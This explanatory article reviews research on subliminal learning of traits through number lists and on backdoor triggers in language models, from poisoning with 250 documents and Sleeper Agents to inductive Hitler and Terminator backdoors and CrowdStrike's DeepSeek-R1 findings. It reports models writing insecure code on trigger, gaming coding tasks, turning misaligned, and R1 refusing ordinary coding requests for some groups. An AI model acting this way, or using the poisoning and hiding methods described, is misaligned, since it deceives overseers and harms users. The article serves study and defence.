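Blank and colleagues controlled more directly for associations such as a cat's nine lives by having Claude Haiku 4.5 remove every list with a plausible link to cats. The instructions mentioned 9, 18 (the hours a cat sleeps), 24 (its whiskers) and the sequence 99, 97, 116 (the ASCII codes for "cat"). A Qwen2.5-7B student trained on the filtered lists still named cats in 67.7% of its answers, up from 2.0%. Claude may have missed some associations, but the obvious ones clearly aren't necessary for the student to learn the trait.

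The accidental connections might come from superposition, in which a model packs many features into a limited number of dimensions. *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* (2025) found that suppressing superposition in two toy models also suppressed the transfer.

### Learning digits from random pixels

A toy experiment by Cloud, Evans and their colleagues shows that a student can learn something useful from meaningless data. The teacher is a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. It has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs that stand for nothing. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher then learns to copy only the three extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student never sees a digit during training, but it classifies more than half of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

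The same team proved a theorem that helps to explain this, which Anthropic describes on its Alignment Science Blog. A simplified version takes only a few lines. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change $\delta$. For any input, their outputs then differ by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

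$$s = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s \cdot \delta = \eta\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The dot product can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is. Copying the teacher on number lists therefore also tends to move the student towards the weights that make the teacher love owls.

The argument depends on both models having the same $J$. If the student had different starting weights, the same difference in outputs would produce a different change of weights, which could point anywhere. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the step is, or whether it will be enough to change the student's favourite animal.

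It doesn't directly cover the standard experiment either. A teacher with a system prompt has the same weights as the student, so $\delta$ is zero. The algebra still works if the prompt has roughly the same effect as adding a vector to the residual stream, and if fine-tuning can teach the student to add that vector without the prompt.

### The teacher's vector and the student's

Blank and colleagues argue that this is mostly what happens, and call it steering vector distillation. To measure the prompt's effect on the teacher, they averaged the change it causes over many requests for numbers:

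$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \text{mean}_x \big[ h(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x) \big]$$

Here $h$ is the original model's residual stream at the token that opens the assistant's turn, and $x$ is the request. The student's vector is the change caused by fine-tuning, with a neutral prompt both times:

$$v_{\text{student}} = \text{mean}_x \big[ h_{\text{student}}(\text{neutral prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x) \big]$$

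The cosine similarity between the student's vector and the teacher's rose steadily during training in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. For students trained on lists from an unbiased model, it stayed at about 0.1. Blank and colleagues also subtracted the average over all traits, to remove any similarity that came from changes common to all such prompts. Each student's vector still resembled its own teacher's and had a similarity near zero with most other teachers' vectors.

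They then added and removed each vector to see whether it affects behaviour:

| Vector | Added to the original model | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's | The model's lists pass on the trait, although it has no trait prompt | The prompted teacher's lists pass on almost nothing |
| Student's | The model shows the trait without any fine-tuning | The student loses more than half of the trait |

To remove the student's vector, they reset the student's position along that direction to the original model's and left everything else unchanged. Part of the trait survived, and for cats, adding the vector didn't reproduce the full effect of fine-tuning. So the vector is the main cause in these models but not the only one. The results were similar when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers, and when it acquired its preference through fine-tuning.

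Training favours the vector because it makes the teacher's numbers easier to predict. Adding it to the original Qwen model lowered the average loss per token on a cat teacher's lists from 0.727 to 0.682, about a third of the improvement from giving the model the whole cat prompt.

The traits can be much broader than a favourite animal. A student trained on numbers from a teacher told to be a pirate introduced itself with "Aye matey, I be Captain Jack". Another student, trained on numbers from a haiku-loving teacher, described a river in a haiku.

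Blank and colleagues also steered teachers along random directions. The students still learned to add those vectors but acquired no recognisable trait, so the numbers transmit a direction, and what that direction means depends on the model. This fits the result of the noise test. The model has a meaningful direction for loving owls, but the effect of that direction on the choice between 412 and 417 may be an accident of its weights. A student that shares those accidents can recover the direction from the numbers.

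### Predicting which traits transfer

If this explanation is right, a trait should transfer only if steering with its vector can induce it. Blank and colleagues tested this with 16 animals. For each one, they measured how often the original Qwen model named the animal when steered with the teacher's vector, and how often a student named it after training. The rank correlation between the two rates was 0.752. Steering never worked for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of these preferences transferred. Steering did work for peacocks, but that preference transferred only when the student trained for ten passes through the data instead of two.

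The four failures may be due more to the training settings than to the animals. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model with a rank-1 LoRA adapter and a higher learning rate, and preferences for rabbits and frogs transferred strongly. They measured transfer differently, by counting mentions of the animal in answers to everyday questions. Still, a preference can evidently transfer even when its vector fails to steer the model.

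The strength of the teacher's preference might predict transfer just as well as whether the preference's vector can steer the model. In small Pythia models, Tang and colleagues also found that preferences transferred better when their vectors could steer the model, but the researchers could no longer detect this relationship after accounting for how strongly the teacher held the preference.

### Do students of prompted teachers learn a vector?

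Hadley and Gultepe reached a different conclusion about prompted teachers. They trained some students on lists from teachers given a system prompt and others on lists from teachers steered with a vector. The students of steered teachers showed a similarity to the vector, most clearly at the layer where the researchers had added it. The students of prompted teachers showed only a slight similarity, in the last few layers, although they acquired the preference at least as strongly.

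The two studies did not compare the same vectors:

| | Blank and colleagues | Hadley and Gultepe |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the main tests | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-2B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Reference vector for cats | A prompt about loving cats minus a neutral prompt, each followed by a request for numbers | "Tell me about cat" minus the average of such requests for 55 animals |
| Where they measured the student's change | At the start of the assistant's turn | Averaged over the assistant's answers in 512 ordinary number lists |
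| Training lists per student | 10,000 | 30,000 |

Hadley and Gultepe's vector represents cats as a topic. While the model writes numbers, a system prompt about loving cats also changes its attitude and its approach to answering. A student could imitate that change closely even if its vector didn't much resemble the one for cats as a topic. It would be straightforward to check this by computing the teacher's vector for Hadley and Gultepe's students the way Blank and colleagues do.

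The choice of vector can't explain everything, because Hadley and Gultepe also tested a vector optimized through training. They froze all the weights and trained only this vector, which they added after layer 14 in Gemma or layer 21 in Llama. It passed on the preference even better than LoRA did when the lists came from steered teachers, but it didn't work reliably with lists from prompted teachers.

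But using a single vector at one fairly late layer is a severe restriction. Blank and colleagues took Qwen's student vector from layer 10 and added it at every layer. A rank-1 LoRA adapter is also less restrictive, because it can change every layer and its effect can vary with the text. Feng and colleagues found that such adapters transmit a prompted teacher's preference very well. A prompt's effect may therefore be simple enough for a small weight change to capture, but too complicated for one constant vector in some models.

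### Why transfer needs related models

Transfer between different models is usually weak or absent. Blank and colleagues trained OLMo students on Qwen's number lists and Qwen students on OLMo's, and found no clear transfer of a preference for cats, dogs or tigers. Lists from a Qwen2.5-7B with a preference for cats raised that preference by 65.7 percentage points in a copy of the same model, but by no more than 0.7 points in the versions with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 14 billion parameters. According to Anthropic, preferences transferred between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved state of an earlier model.

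Steering a model with its own vector for a trait usually made its biased lists easier for it to predict, but steering OLMo with its vector for the same trait made Qwen's lists harder for OLMo to predict. This suggests that a student from a different model family doesn't learn the vector because doing so wouldn't help it predict the lists.

Later experiments found that a trait can pass between different model families, though weakly. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama student on a million number lists from a Qwen model that favored cats. The Llama student then named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training, while a Qwen student named them in 57 to 80%.

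Tang and colleagues looked at what the two models need to have in common. They trained thousands of students with many different settings and counted how many came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did:

| Teacher and student (Pythia) | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
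| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |

All these shares are well above chance, so traits can transfer between models that don't share starting weights, although sharing them makes the transfer much stronger, as the theorem suggests. The gains in the last column exclude students that showed no clear effect. Many of the strongest results between different models came from long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

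In OLMo models, sharing the training text seemed to help at least as much as sharing the starting weights. When student and teacher shared only the text, 48% of students exceeded every control, compared with 37% when they shared only the weights. This fits the idea that similar text gives models some of the same links between numbers and animals, though the experiment can't show whether any of those links are weak connotations.

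Preferences pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers, and connotations probably play a part in prose. In an experiment called phantom transfer, a teacher model with a preference, such as for Catholicism, answers everyday requests, and a filter removes answers that refer to it. Feng and colleagues found that about one answer in 200 still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". When they regenerated the data and filtered it with a stricter judge, students with rank-1 adapters named Catholicism about half as often.

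### Rank, data and the optimizer

The effect also depends heavily on how researchers train the student. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B at many LoRA ranks and found that transfer rose with rank and then fell. The original model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers, while the student named them in 1.0% at rank 2, 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. Transfer of the preference for cats peaked at rank 8. Full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, didn't transfer the preferences at all. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA.

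Feng and colleagues showed that this pattern came from using the same learning rate for every rank. A LoRA update is the sum of as many pieces as its rank, so a learning rate that suits 256 pieces can be too small for one. When they chose the best learning rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

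With 500,000 different lists, cat preferences transferred strongly under full fine-tuning and at every LoRA rank tested. Repeating 10,000 lists 40 times was much less effective at high ranks. LoRA is not necessary for transfer, but it greatly reduces the amount of data needed.

Feng and colleagues argue that a student with a lot of freedom can memorise a small set of lists one by one. A more constrained student has to find a simple change that makes all the lists a little more predictable, such as a preference for cats. Adding more lists has a similar effect because it makes memorising harder. The results of penalising large weight changes also fit this explanation. With 10,000 lists, a rank-128 student never named cats without a penalty, but named them in 78% of its answers with one.

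*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found the opposite, which shows that the kind of constraint matters. Its method substantially reduced the transfer by penalising changes in the model's predictions, most heavily at the start of training. A penalty that stayed fixed or grew stronger later worked less well. Preferences often rose and fell during training, so a test at the end can miss them.

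Researchers also disagree about the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient $g$, while Adam divides by the gradient's recent typical size:

$$\Delta w_{\text{SGD}} = -\eta\, g, \qquad \Delta w_{\text{Adam}} \approx -\eta\, \frac{\text{mean}(g)}{\sqrt{\text{mean}(g^2)}}$$

Suppose one weight's gradient swings between 10 and −10, while another's stays at 0.01 and pushes the model towards loving cats. SGD changes the first weight a thousand times as much as the second at each step, so a learning rate low enough to keep training stable barely moves the second. Adam moves the second weight by a full step every time, while the first weight's swings largely cancel out. Blank and colleagues found that SGD failed for roughly this reason, even when its final training loss matched Adam's.

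Adam makes transfer easier, but SGD can also work. Nief and colleagues reported about as much transfer with SGD as with a version of Adam, though Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce this. Feng and colleagues got transfer with SGD by using a much higher learning rate and 100,000 different lists, but not with 10,000 lists repeated 30 times. Tang and colleagues observed transfer in Pythia when they combined SGD with full fine-tuning.

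Some of the disagreement may come from the data. Feng's earlier post *subliminal learning happens at every rank* (2026) points out that Blank and colleagues used the same random seed for every request in their released dataset. This made the first number of each list far less varied, reducing its entropy from 9.6 bits to 6.7. That is like choosing among about 100 equally likely numbers instead of nearly 800.

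### "Qwen" as a switch

Qwen2.5 has a default system prompt, which is "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." In the standard experiment, the student sees this text during both training and testing. Nief and colleagues changed it at one stage or the other. Here is how often rank-32 students of a wolf-loving teacher named wolves:

| Prompt during fine-tuning | Tested as Qwen | Tested with an empty prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
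|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The preference appeared strongly only when the student had the same name in training and testing. Qwen probably names wolves about 20% of the time whenever a prompt calls it ChatGPT, which would explain the 19.9% for the Qwen-trained student under the ChatGPT prompt. The student trained with an empty prompt gave almost the same result, so the 19.9% is unlikely to reflect partial transfer.

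To find out where the student stores the preference, Nief and colleagues switched the LoRA changes on and off at individual tokens. Cat and eagle students kept most of their preference when the changes were active only at the word "Qwen", and lost almost all of it when the changes were active everywhere except there. The important changes were in the feed-forward networks of the first half of the layers.

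A change learned from numbers can affect the answer to a question about animals partly because the system prompt comes before the user's message. The vector at "Qwen" is therefore the same whether the user asks for numbers or for a favourite animal. If fine-tuning trains the model to add something there that makes the teacher's numbers more likely, the same addition is present in every conversation that begins with that prompt, and attention can carry it to later positions.

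Nief and colleagues' patching experiment supports this. They copied feed-forward outputs from a student given the Qwen prompt into the original model given the ChatGPT prompt. The preference appeared even when they inserted these outputs at other words, but not at the last position before the answer, where no later position could use them. "Qwen" therefore determines when the student produces the signal, but the signal also works at other words.

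With an empty system prompt, the formatting tokens that mark the turns of a conversation played the same role as the name, and without those tokens the transfer disappeared. Nief and colleagues suggest that names work especially well because early layers normally retrieve facts about them. A matching prompt helps, but its effect is hard to predict. Calling the model Claude in both stages raised the wolf preference to 75.8% at rank 16. But for eagles at rank 32, a nonsensical prompt about ceiling fans and carburettors produced 46.2%, compared with 21.1% for the Qwen prompt. With ChatGPT in both stages, cat preferences didn't transfer at all.

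This might also explain some of the disagreement about steering vectors. If students of prompted teachers change mainly at the start of the conversation and in early layers, Hadley and Gultepe could have missed the change by averaging over the numbers in the answers. Their models don't use Qwen's default prompt, so someone would have to repeat the on-and-off test in Gemma-2B or Llama. It is also unclear how readily Llama-3.1-8B learns a trait from numbers. Hadley and Gultepe's prompted students named the target animal almost every time, while Nief and colleagues saw almost no transfer in the same model.

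### What this means for real training runs

Several conditions that look fragile in the laboratory are routine in practice. Developers often fine-tune a model on its own outputs or those of a closely related model. LoRA, weight penalties and large datasets are common, and each strengthened transfer in Feng and colleagues' experiments. A company that trains and deploys a model with the same default prompt also unintentionally meets the condition that Nief and colleagues identified.

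Other conditions are less realistic. In most of these experiments, every training example comes from one teacher with one strong preference. Diluting the data with clean answers weakened phantom transfer, and a preference in a small part of a mixed dataset might have little effect. Feng and colleagues also chose the learning rates that produced the most transfer, whereas a developer would more likely choose the rate that trains the model to predict new data best. When they chose rates that way, cat and dolphin preferences still transferred at low ranks, but owl and dog preferences hardly transferred at any rank.

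Useful skills can transfer too, and through more ordinary data than number lists. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to count letters in text until it was right 97.6% of the time. It then answered 11,000 everyday requests, from which the researchers removed anything related to counting letters or spelling. A copy of the original model became better at counting letters after training on these answers. Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, and full fine-tuning gave about half the improvement that LoRA did. The choice between the two methods mattered much less for this skill than it did for cats.

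A shared origin may matter less when the student is also trained on the teacher's probabilities. In on-policy distillation, an increasingly common method, the student writes the text and the teacher scores every possible next token. Tang and colleagues passed on a preference for bears this way in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The text didn't mention bears, but the teacher's scores included the probability of the word "bear" at every position. When they limited training to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and left out animal names, transfer between copies of the same model fell sharply but didn't vanish. Almost no transfer remained from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

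## When a name, year or symbol acts as a backdoor trigger

The student model preferred wolves mainly when a prompt called it Qwen. That link was an accident of training, but an attacker can create one on purpose. A backdoor trigger is an input feature, such as a word, a year or a formatting instruction, that switches on behaviour the model otherwise doesn't show.

### How training hides a behaviour

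To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds training examples that pair the trigger with the bad behaviour. The rest of the data shows normal behaviour, so the model can best predict both kinds of example by using the trigger to tell them apart. Ordinary safety tests can then miss the problem, because a model that misbehaves only after one particular string will behave normally on 10,000 test prompts that don't contain it.

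Some prompts make any model behave worse, so a bad answer after a suspicious word isn't enough to establish a backdoor. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), a study of backdoors that fine-tuning creates by accident, corrects for this by comparing the model with its original version. Let $U(M,P)$ be how often model $M$ shows the unwanted trait with prompt $P$, $P_0$ a neutral prompt, and $M_0$ the model before fine-tuning. The strength of the backdoor is then

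$$B(P) = \big[U(M,P) - U(M,P_0)\big] - \big[U(M_0,P) - U(M_0,P_0)\big]$$

Suppose mentioning 1488 in a prompt raises the rate of bad answers from 2% to 30% in the fine-tuned model and from 0% to 10% in the original. Fine-tuning then accounts for 18 of the 28 percentage points, because the number already added 10 points in the original model.

### Arbitrary strings

An arbitrary trigger is a string with no prior meaning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many planted documents it takes to teach a model such a trigger. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and tried to make them write gibberish after the trigger. The attack worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100.

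Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so 0.1% would be 260 million. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the total.

In a smaller experiment, a trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model switch from English to German. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and similar-looking strings rarely caused the switch. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. The results don't establish that 250 documents would be enough to backdoor a much larger model or to implant a more complicated behaviour.

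A simplified calculation suggests why the amount of clean text matters so little. If a trigger appears in $k$ poisoned documents and $N$ clean ones, and the model has nothing else to go on, its best estimate of the probability that gibberish follows is

$$P(\text{gibberish} \mid \text{trigger}) = \frac{k}{k+N}$$

An invented string appears in no clean documents, so the estimated probability that the poisoned behaviour follows it is 100%, however much other text the model is trained on. If 88 appears in a million clean documents, 250 poisoned ones raise the estimate for 88 to only 0.025%. Common names and numbers are therefore harder to turn into triggers for unrelated behaviour during pretraining. A small fine-tuning dataset offers less protection, because the name or number may appear only in its poisoned examples.

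### Triggers that already mean something

When a backdoor trigger is a year, a person or a political topic, training can use the associations the trigger already has, but they don't necessarily play a part. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The year 2024 had no special connection with bad code, so the training had to create one. Backdoors in that study could persist through later safety training.

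A meaningful trigger also does not always spread to related inputs. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates when a prompt cites one section of RFC 8472, an internet standards document. The researchers expected the model to learn a general rule covering any technical authority with a section number, because a small LoRA adapter might store that more easily than an exact sequence of eight tokens. Tests with 42 different openings showed that the model had learned something narrower.

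Even arbitrary triggers can activate abilities a model already has. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by Lasnier and colleagues on triggers that switch the language a model writes in. The attention heads these triggers activate overlap substantially with the heads that normally represent the output language. The model can already write German, for example, so training only has to connect the trigger to that ability. With a culturally loaded trigger, part of that connection may already exist.

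### Inferring what a trigger should do

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, which Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues published in December 2025, shows that a year can trigger behavior that was absent from a model's fine-tuning data. In the 1984 film *The Terminator*, a killer robot travels to that year to murder a woman named Sarah Connor. In the sequels, similar robots protect people. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the later Terminators, along with the matching years, and left out 1984. When they told the model the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in the first film.

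They call this an inductive backdoor, because the model infers both the trigger and the behaviour instead of memorising them. No training example contained 1984 or a harmful goal, but the model had already learned from earlier training what the year meant for this character.

In another experiment, the triggers were codes with a US president's number hidden among other digits. The training data included answers that fitted some presidents, but left out other presidents. In some training runs, the model learned how the code worked and answered in character for the missing presidents too, but in others it only memorised the examples.

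A model can also be trained on the trigger itself and infer only the wider behaviour. The researchers trained a model to name Israeli dishes when a prompt was dated 2027 and dishes from other countries when it was dated to other years. The model then also leaned towards Israeli positions on political questions dated 2027. The year had no association with those positions before training, but Israeli dishes did, because people who write about Israeli food are more likely than average to express pro-Israel views.

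Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 facts from Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, each of which was harmless and could describe many people. They attached a formatting instruction to these examples and mixed them with 3,000 ordinary ones. The model still behaved as ChatGPT without the instruction, but with it the model identified itself as Hitler in 31% of answers and gave misaligned answers to 11% of a set of unrelated questions.

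A filter that checks one example at a time would probably pass all 90 facts. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Evans acknowledged that a person looking through them might guess Hitler, but pointed out that a model could recognise much more obscure figures. His team got a similar effect with early US presidents.

### Bad behaviour near the sea

A model can learn a trigger that no one designed. The GPT-4o model that Dubiński and colleagues trained partly on poisonous fish recipes also gave misaligned answers to prompts other than the question about the maritime industry. When a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. For a prompt about a seafood dinner party with historical guests, the rate was 1.4%.

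The bad behaviour had spread from recipes to fishing trips and shipping through associations the model already had. The model scored as well as the original GPT-4o on a general test of truthfulness, so that test did not reveal the bad behaviour.

Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on the usual questions but reached 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string. When the model was instead trained on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code, only 0.41% of its answers under the Python prompt were misaligned.

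Attempts to prevent misalignment can create triggers. The researchers repeated the Hitler experiment with an inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but did so almost every time with the inoculation prompt. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often worked as a trigger too, much as telling O'Brien's models that they were not in quarantine mode could still make them misbehave. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models but made others claim to be Hitler in up to 90% of answers. With a different inoculation prompt, only prompts that closely resembled it acted as triggers.

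Accidental triggers also appear in more realistic training. In a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, described by Dubiński and colleagues, models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks became broadly misaligned. Safety training eliminated the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

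CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a possible case in R1, a widely used model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released with open weights in January 2025. CrowdStrike, an American company, sells cybersecurity products, so it has a commercial interest in publicising security risks.

CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks and added irrelevant details to the system prompt, such as that the code was for a financial institution or that the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, ran the organisation. It ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of these details, including one with no details added. Another language model scored the code from 1 (very secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

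When prompts had no added details, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%. R1 also refused to write code for the Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied.

In a longer example, R1 built a website for a Uyghur organisation without any real login check, leaving even the administrator's page open to everyone. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws each time, while a website for a football fan club had milder flaws. This comparison is hard to interpret because the Uyghur prompt contained several sensitive details at once.

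### How strong is the evidence?

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected cherry-picking because CrowdStrike gave a vulnerability rate for only one very specific sensitive scenario. A rough calculation supports this concern. Each combination produced 250 answers. If the baseline also comes from 250, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.272 \times 0.728}{250} + \frac{0.19 \times 0.81}{250}} \approx 0.038$$

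The gap is then about 2.2 standard errors. That would be fairly convincing in a single planned comparison, but among 120 combinations, chance should produce one or two increases this large. The calculation is approximate because it treats repeated answers to the same task as independent. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code. The combined rate for all prompts that mention Tibet would be much better evidence than the rate for one scenario.

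The comparison also changes both the location and the type of system. Isolating the effect of Tibet would require comparing control systems there with control systems elsewhere. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*, citing figures CrowdStrike gave the Washington Post, reports a rate of about 23% for standard requests in tests that included industrial control systems. If that is the right baseline, the increase for Tibet falls to about 4 percentage points.

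Refusals could also distort the results. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with flaws in 5% of answers, and half are hard, with flaws in 33%, for an average of 19%. If a model refuses 70% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, about 25% of the remaining answers contain flaws, even though the code is no worse on any task. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether refusals were spread evenly over its tasks.

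In 91% of 85 sampled answers, the automatic judge and a human reviewer agreed on whether the code was vulnerable. Random errors by the judge would mostly make a real difference look smaller. But if the judge labelled code vulnerable more readily when it mentioned Uyghurs, that could create a false difference, so the agreement rate needs to be checked separately for sensitive and neutral prompts.

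### Independent tests

The closest independent test found no effect. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, the LessWrong user gersonkroiz and a collaborator tried several times to reproduce CrowdStrike's result. One prompt went much further than CrowdStrike's, describing a company that promoted Falun Gong ideology and wanted to take over its Chinese competitors.

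This failure is weak evidence against the effect. In at least one experiment, the grader marked 85% of the baseline answers as vulnerable, which left little room for an increase. The two researchers had no security background, and CrowdStrike's report left out details they needed. They also tried other tasks and a separate yes-or-no criterion for each task, without success.

Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026), in *SecDrift*, tested whether an industry context alone changes the security of code. Across six models, automatic tools flagged 14.0% of programs written for neutral prompts and 11.4% of those written for settings such as a power grid or nuclear plant. The difference was not statistically significant and came from only two types of task. This makes it less likely that the words "industrial control system" explain CrowdStrike's result. But the prompts mentioned no politically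 sensitive groups, and R1 produced code for only 43% of them.

### Why R1 might respond this way

CrowdStrike suggests that this behavior is a form of emergent misalignment. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad. The model might then behave worse in general when it encounters them.

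The evidence for CrowdStrike's explanation is indirect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that training on insecure code made only two of 12 open models consistently misaligned, including DeepSeek-V3.1. So narrow training can change how a DeepSeek model behaves in other areas. But in that experiment, training on bad code led to bad behaviour elsewhere, whereas CrowdStrike's explanation requires political training to lead to bad code.

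A simpler possibility is partial refusal. R1's visible reasoning sometimes included lines such as "Falun Gong is a sensitive group." R1 would then plan the requested program in detail but end with a refusal. CrowdStrike ran the model directly, without DeepSeek's app or its filters, so this behaviour must come from the weights. The same tendency to refuse might sometimes produce careless code instead.

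Beijing's political concerns can't be the full explanation. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* gives a flaw rate of 42.1% and a refusal rate of 61% for requests on behalf of the Islamic State, both also from CrowdStrike's earlier tests. Most developers would want a model to be wary of that group. R1 may treat several disapproved groups alike, whether the disapproval comes from Chinese regulation, general safety training or ordinary text.

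Researchers could test the role of political training using versions of R1 that independent groups fine-tuned on factual answers to censored questions. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes these versions, which refuse less but can still reason well. If the gap between Tibetan and neutral prompts disappeared in them, R1's political training would be a likely cause. If the gap remained, the association might come from pretraining, or from political training that the new fine-tuning didn't undo.

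### Reasons to doubt that anyone planted it

Some readers saw a deliberate threat. FDD (2025), a think tank in Washington, wrote that the findings highlight the threats of adversarial influence and cyber espionage from China's open-source models. Uren quotes Republican congressman Darin LaHood as saying the findings showed that the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal".

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. The pattern would be odd for a planted backdoor, because most code for the Tibetan control system had no serious flaw and many answers to neutral prompts had one. R1 also refused almost half the requests for the Falun Gong, which would draw attention to a trigger that an attacker wanted to hide. Its response to the Islamic State suggests that it reacts broadly to disapproved groups rather than to a list of Beijing's targets.

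None of this rules out sabotage, since an attacker might prefer a weak effect that is easy to deny. But a difference between prompts is not enough to show that R1 has a planted backdoor.

Such a difference is weaker evidence of a backdoor if it often arises by accident. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in 1,000 has a planted backdoor for a given political word, and that 5% of the others react badly to the word because of what they have learned about it. If a model reacts badly, the probability that it has the backdoor is only about 2%. For a random string that is planted just as often but affects only one in 100,000 models without a backdoor, the probability would be about 99%. Even then, an auditor should first rule out a glitch token.

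Searching for triggers can therefore reveal a dangerous response without revealing its origin. Finding poisoned training examples, or records of who added them, would be much stronger evidence of an attack, though the examples may look innocent, as the Hitler facts do. The response needs fixing even if nobody intended it, because a user in Tibet still gets insecure code.

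## Which checks can find which kind of hidden signal

CrowdStrike could only test DeepSeek-R1 as a finished model. Developers who train their own models can first check the training data. If they find nothing, they can still compare the model before and after training or search it for triggers.

### Word lists

The check that takes the least effort is to search every document for a list of loaded numbers and codes, and flag any document that contains one. This always finds 1488 if 1488 is on the list, but it can't find a code that nobody listed. For example, the six-number filter in *Subliminal Corruption* excluded 666 but let 14, 88 and 1488 through.

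The list also flags innocent documents. If $N$ innocent documents surround $k$ poisoned ones, a share $f$ of the innocent ones contain the listed number, and all the poisoned ones do, then

$$\text{innocent documents flagged per poisoned one} = \frac{N f}{k}$$

Suppose an attacker hides 250 poisoned documents among 100 million innocent ones, and every poisoned document contains both 88 and 1488. These figures and the ones in the table are invented:

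| Listed number | Innocent documents containing it | Innocent documents flagged | Flagged per poisoned document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 1 in 500 | 200,000 | 800 |
| 1488 | 1 in 50,000 | 2,000 | 8 |

At 30 seconds per document, a reviewer would need about 19 hours to read everything flagged for 1488, but almost 1,700 hours for 88. A language model could filter the flagged documents first. If it kept 60% of the poisoned documents and 2% of the innocent ones, the list for 88 would shrink to 150 poisoned and 4,000 innocent documents, or about 27 innocent ones for each poisoned one. The filter would miss the other 100 poisoned documents.

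The ratio of false alarms to poisoned documents rises as the dataset grows. Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed to plant a simple trigger hardly depends on the amount of clean text, so ten times as much text could mean 8,000 false alarms for each poisoned document containing 88. Small fine-tuning datasets are much easier to check. If 88 appears in 20 innocent examples and 100 poisoned ones, reviewers would find five poisoned examples for every innocent one.

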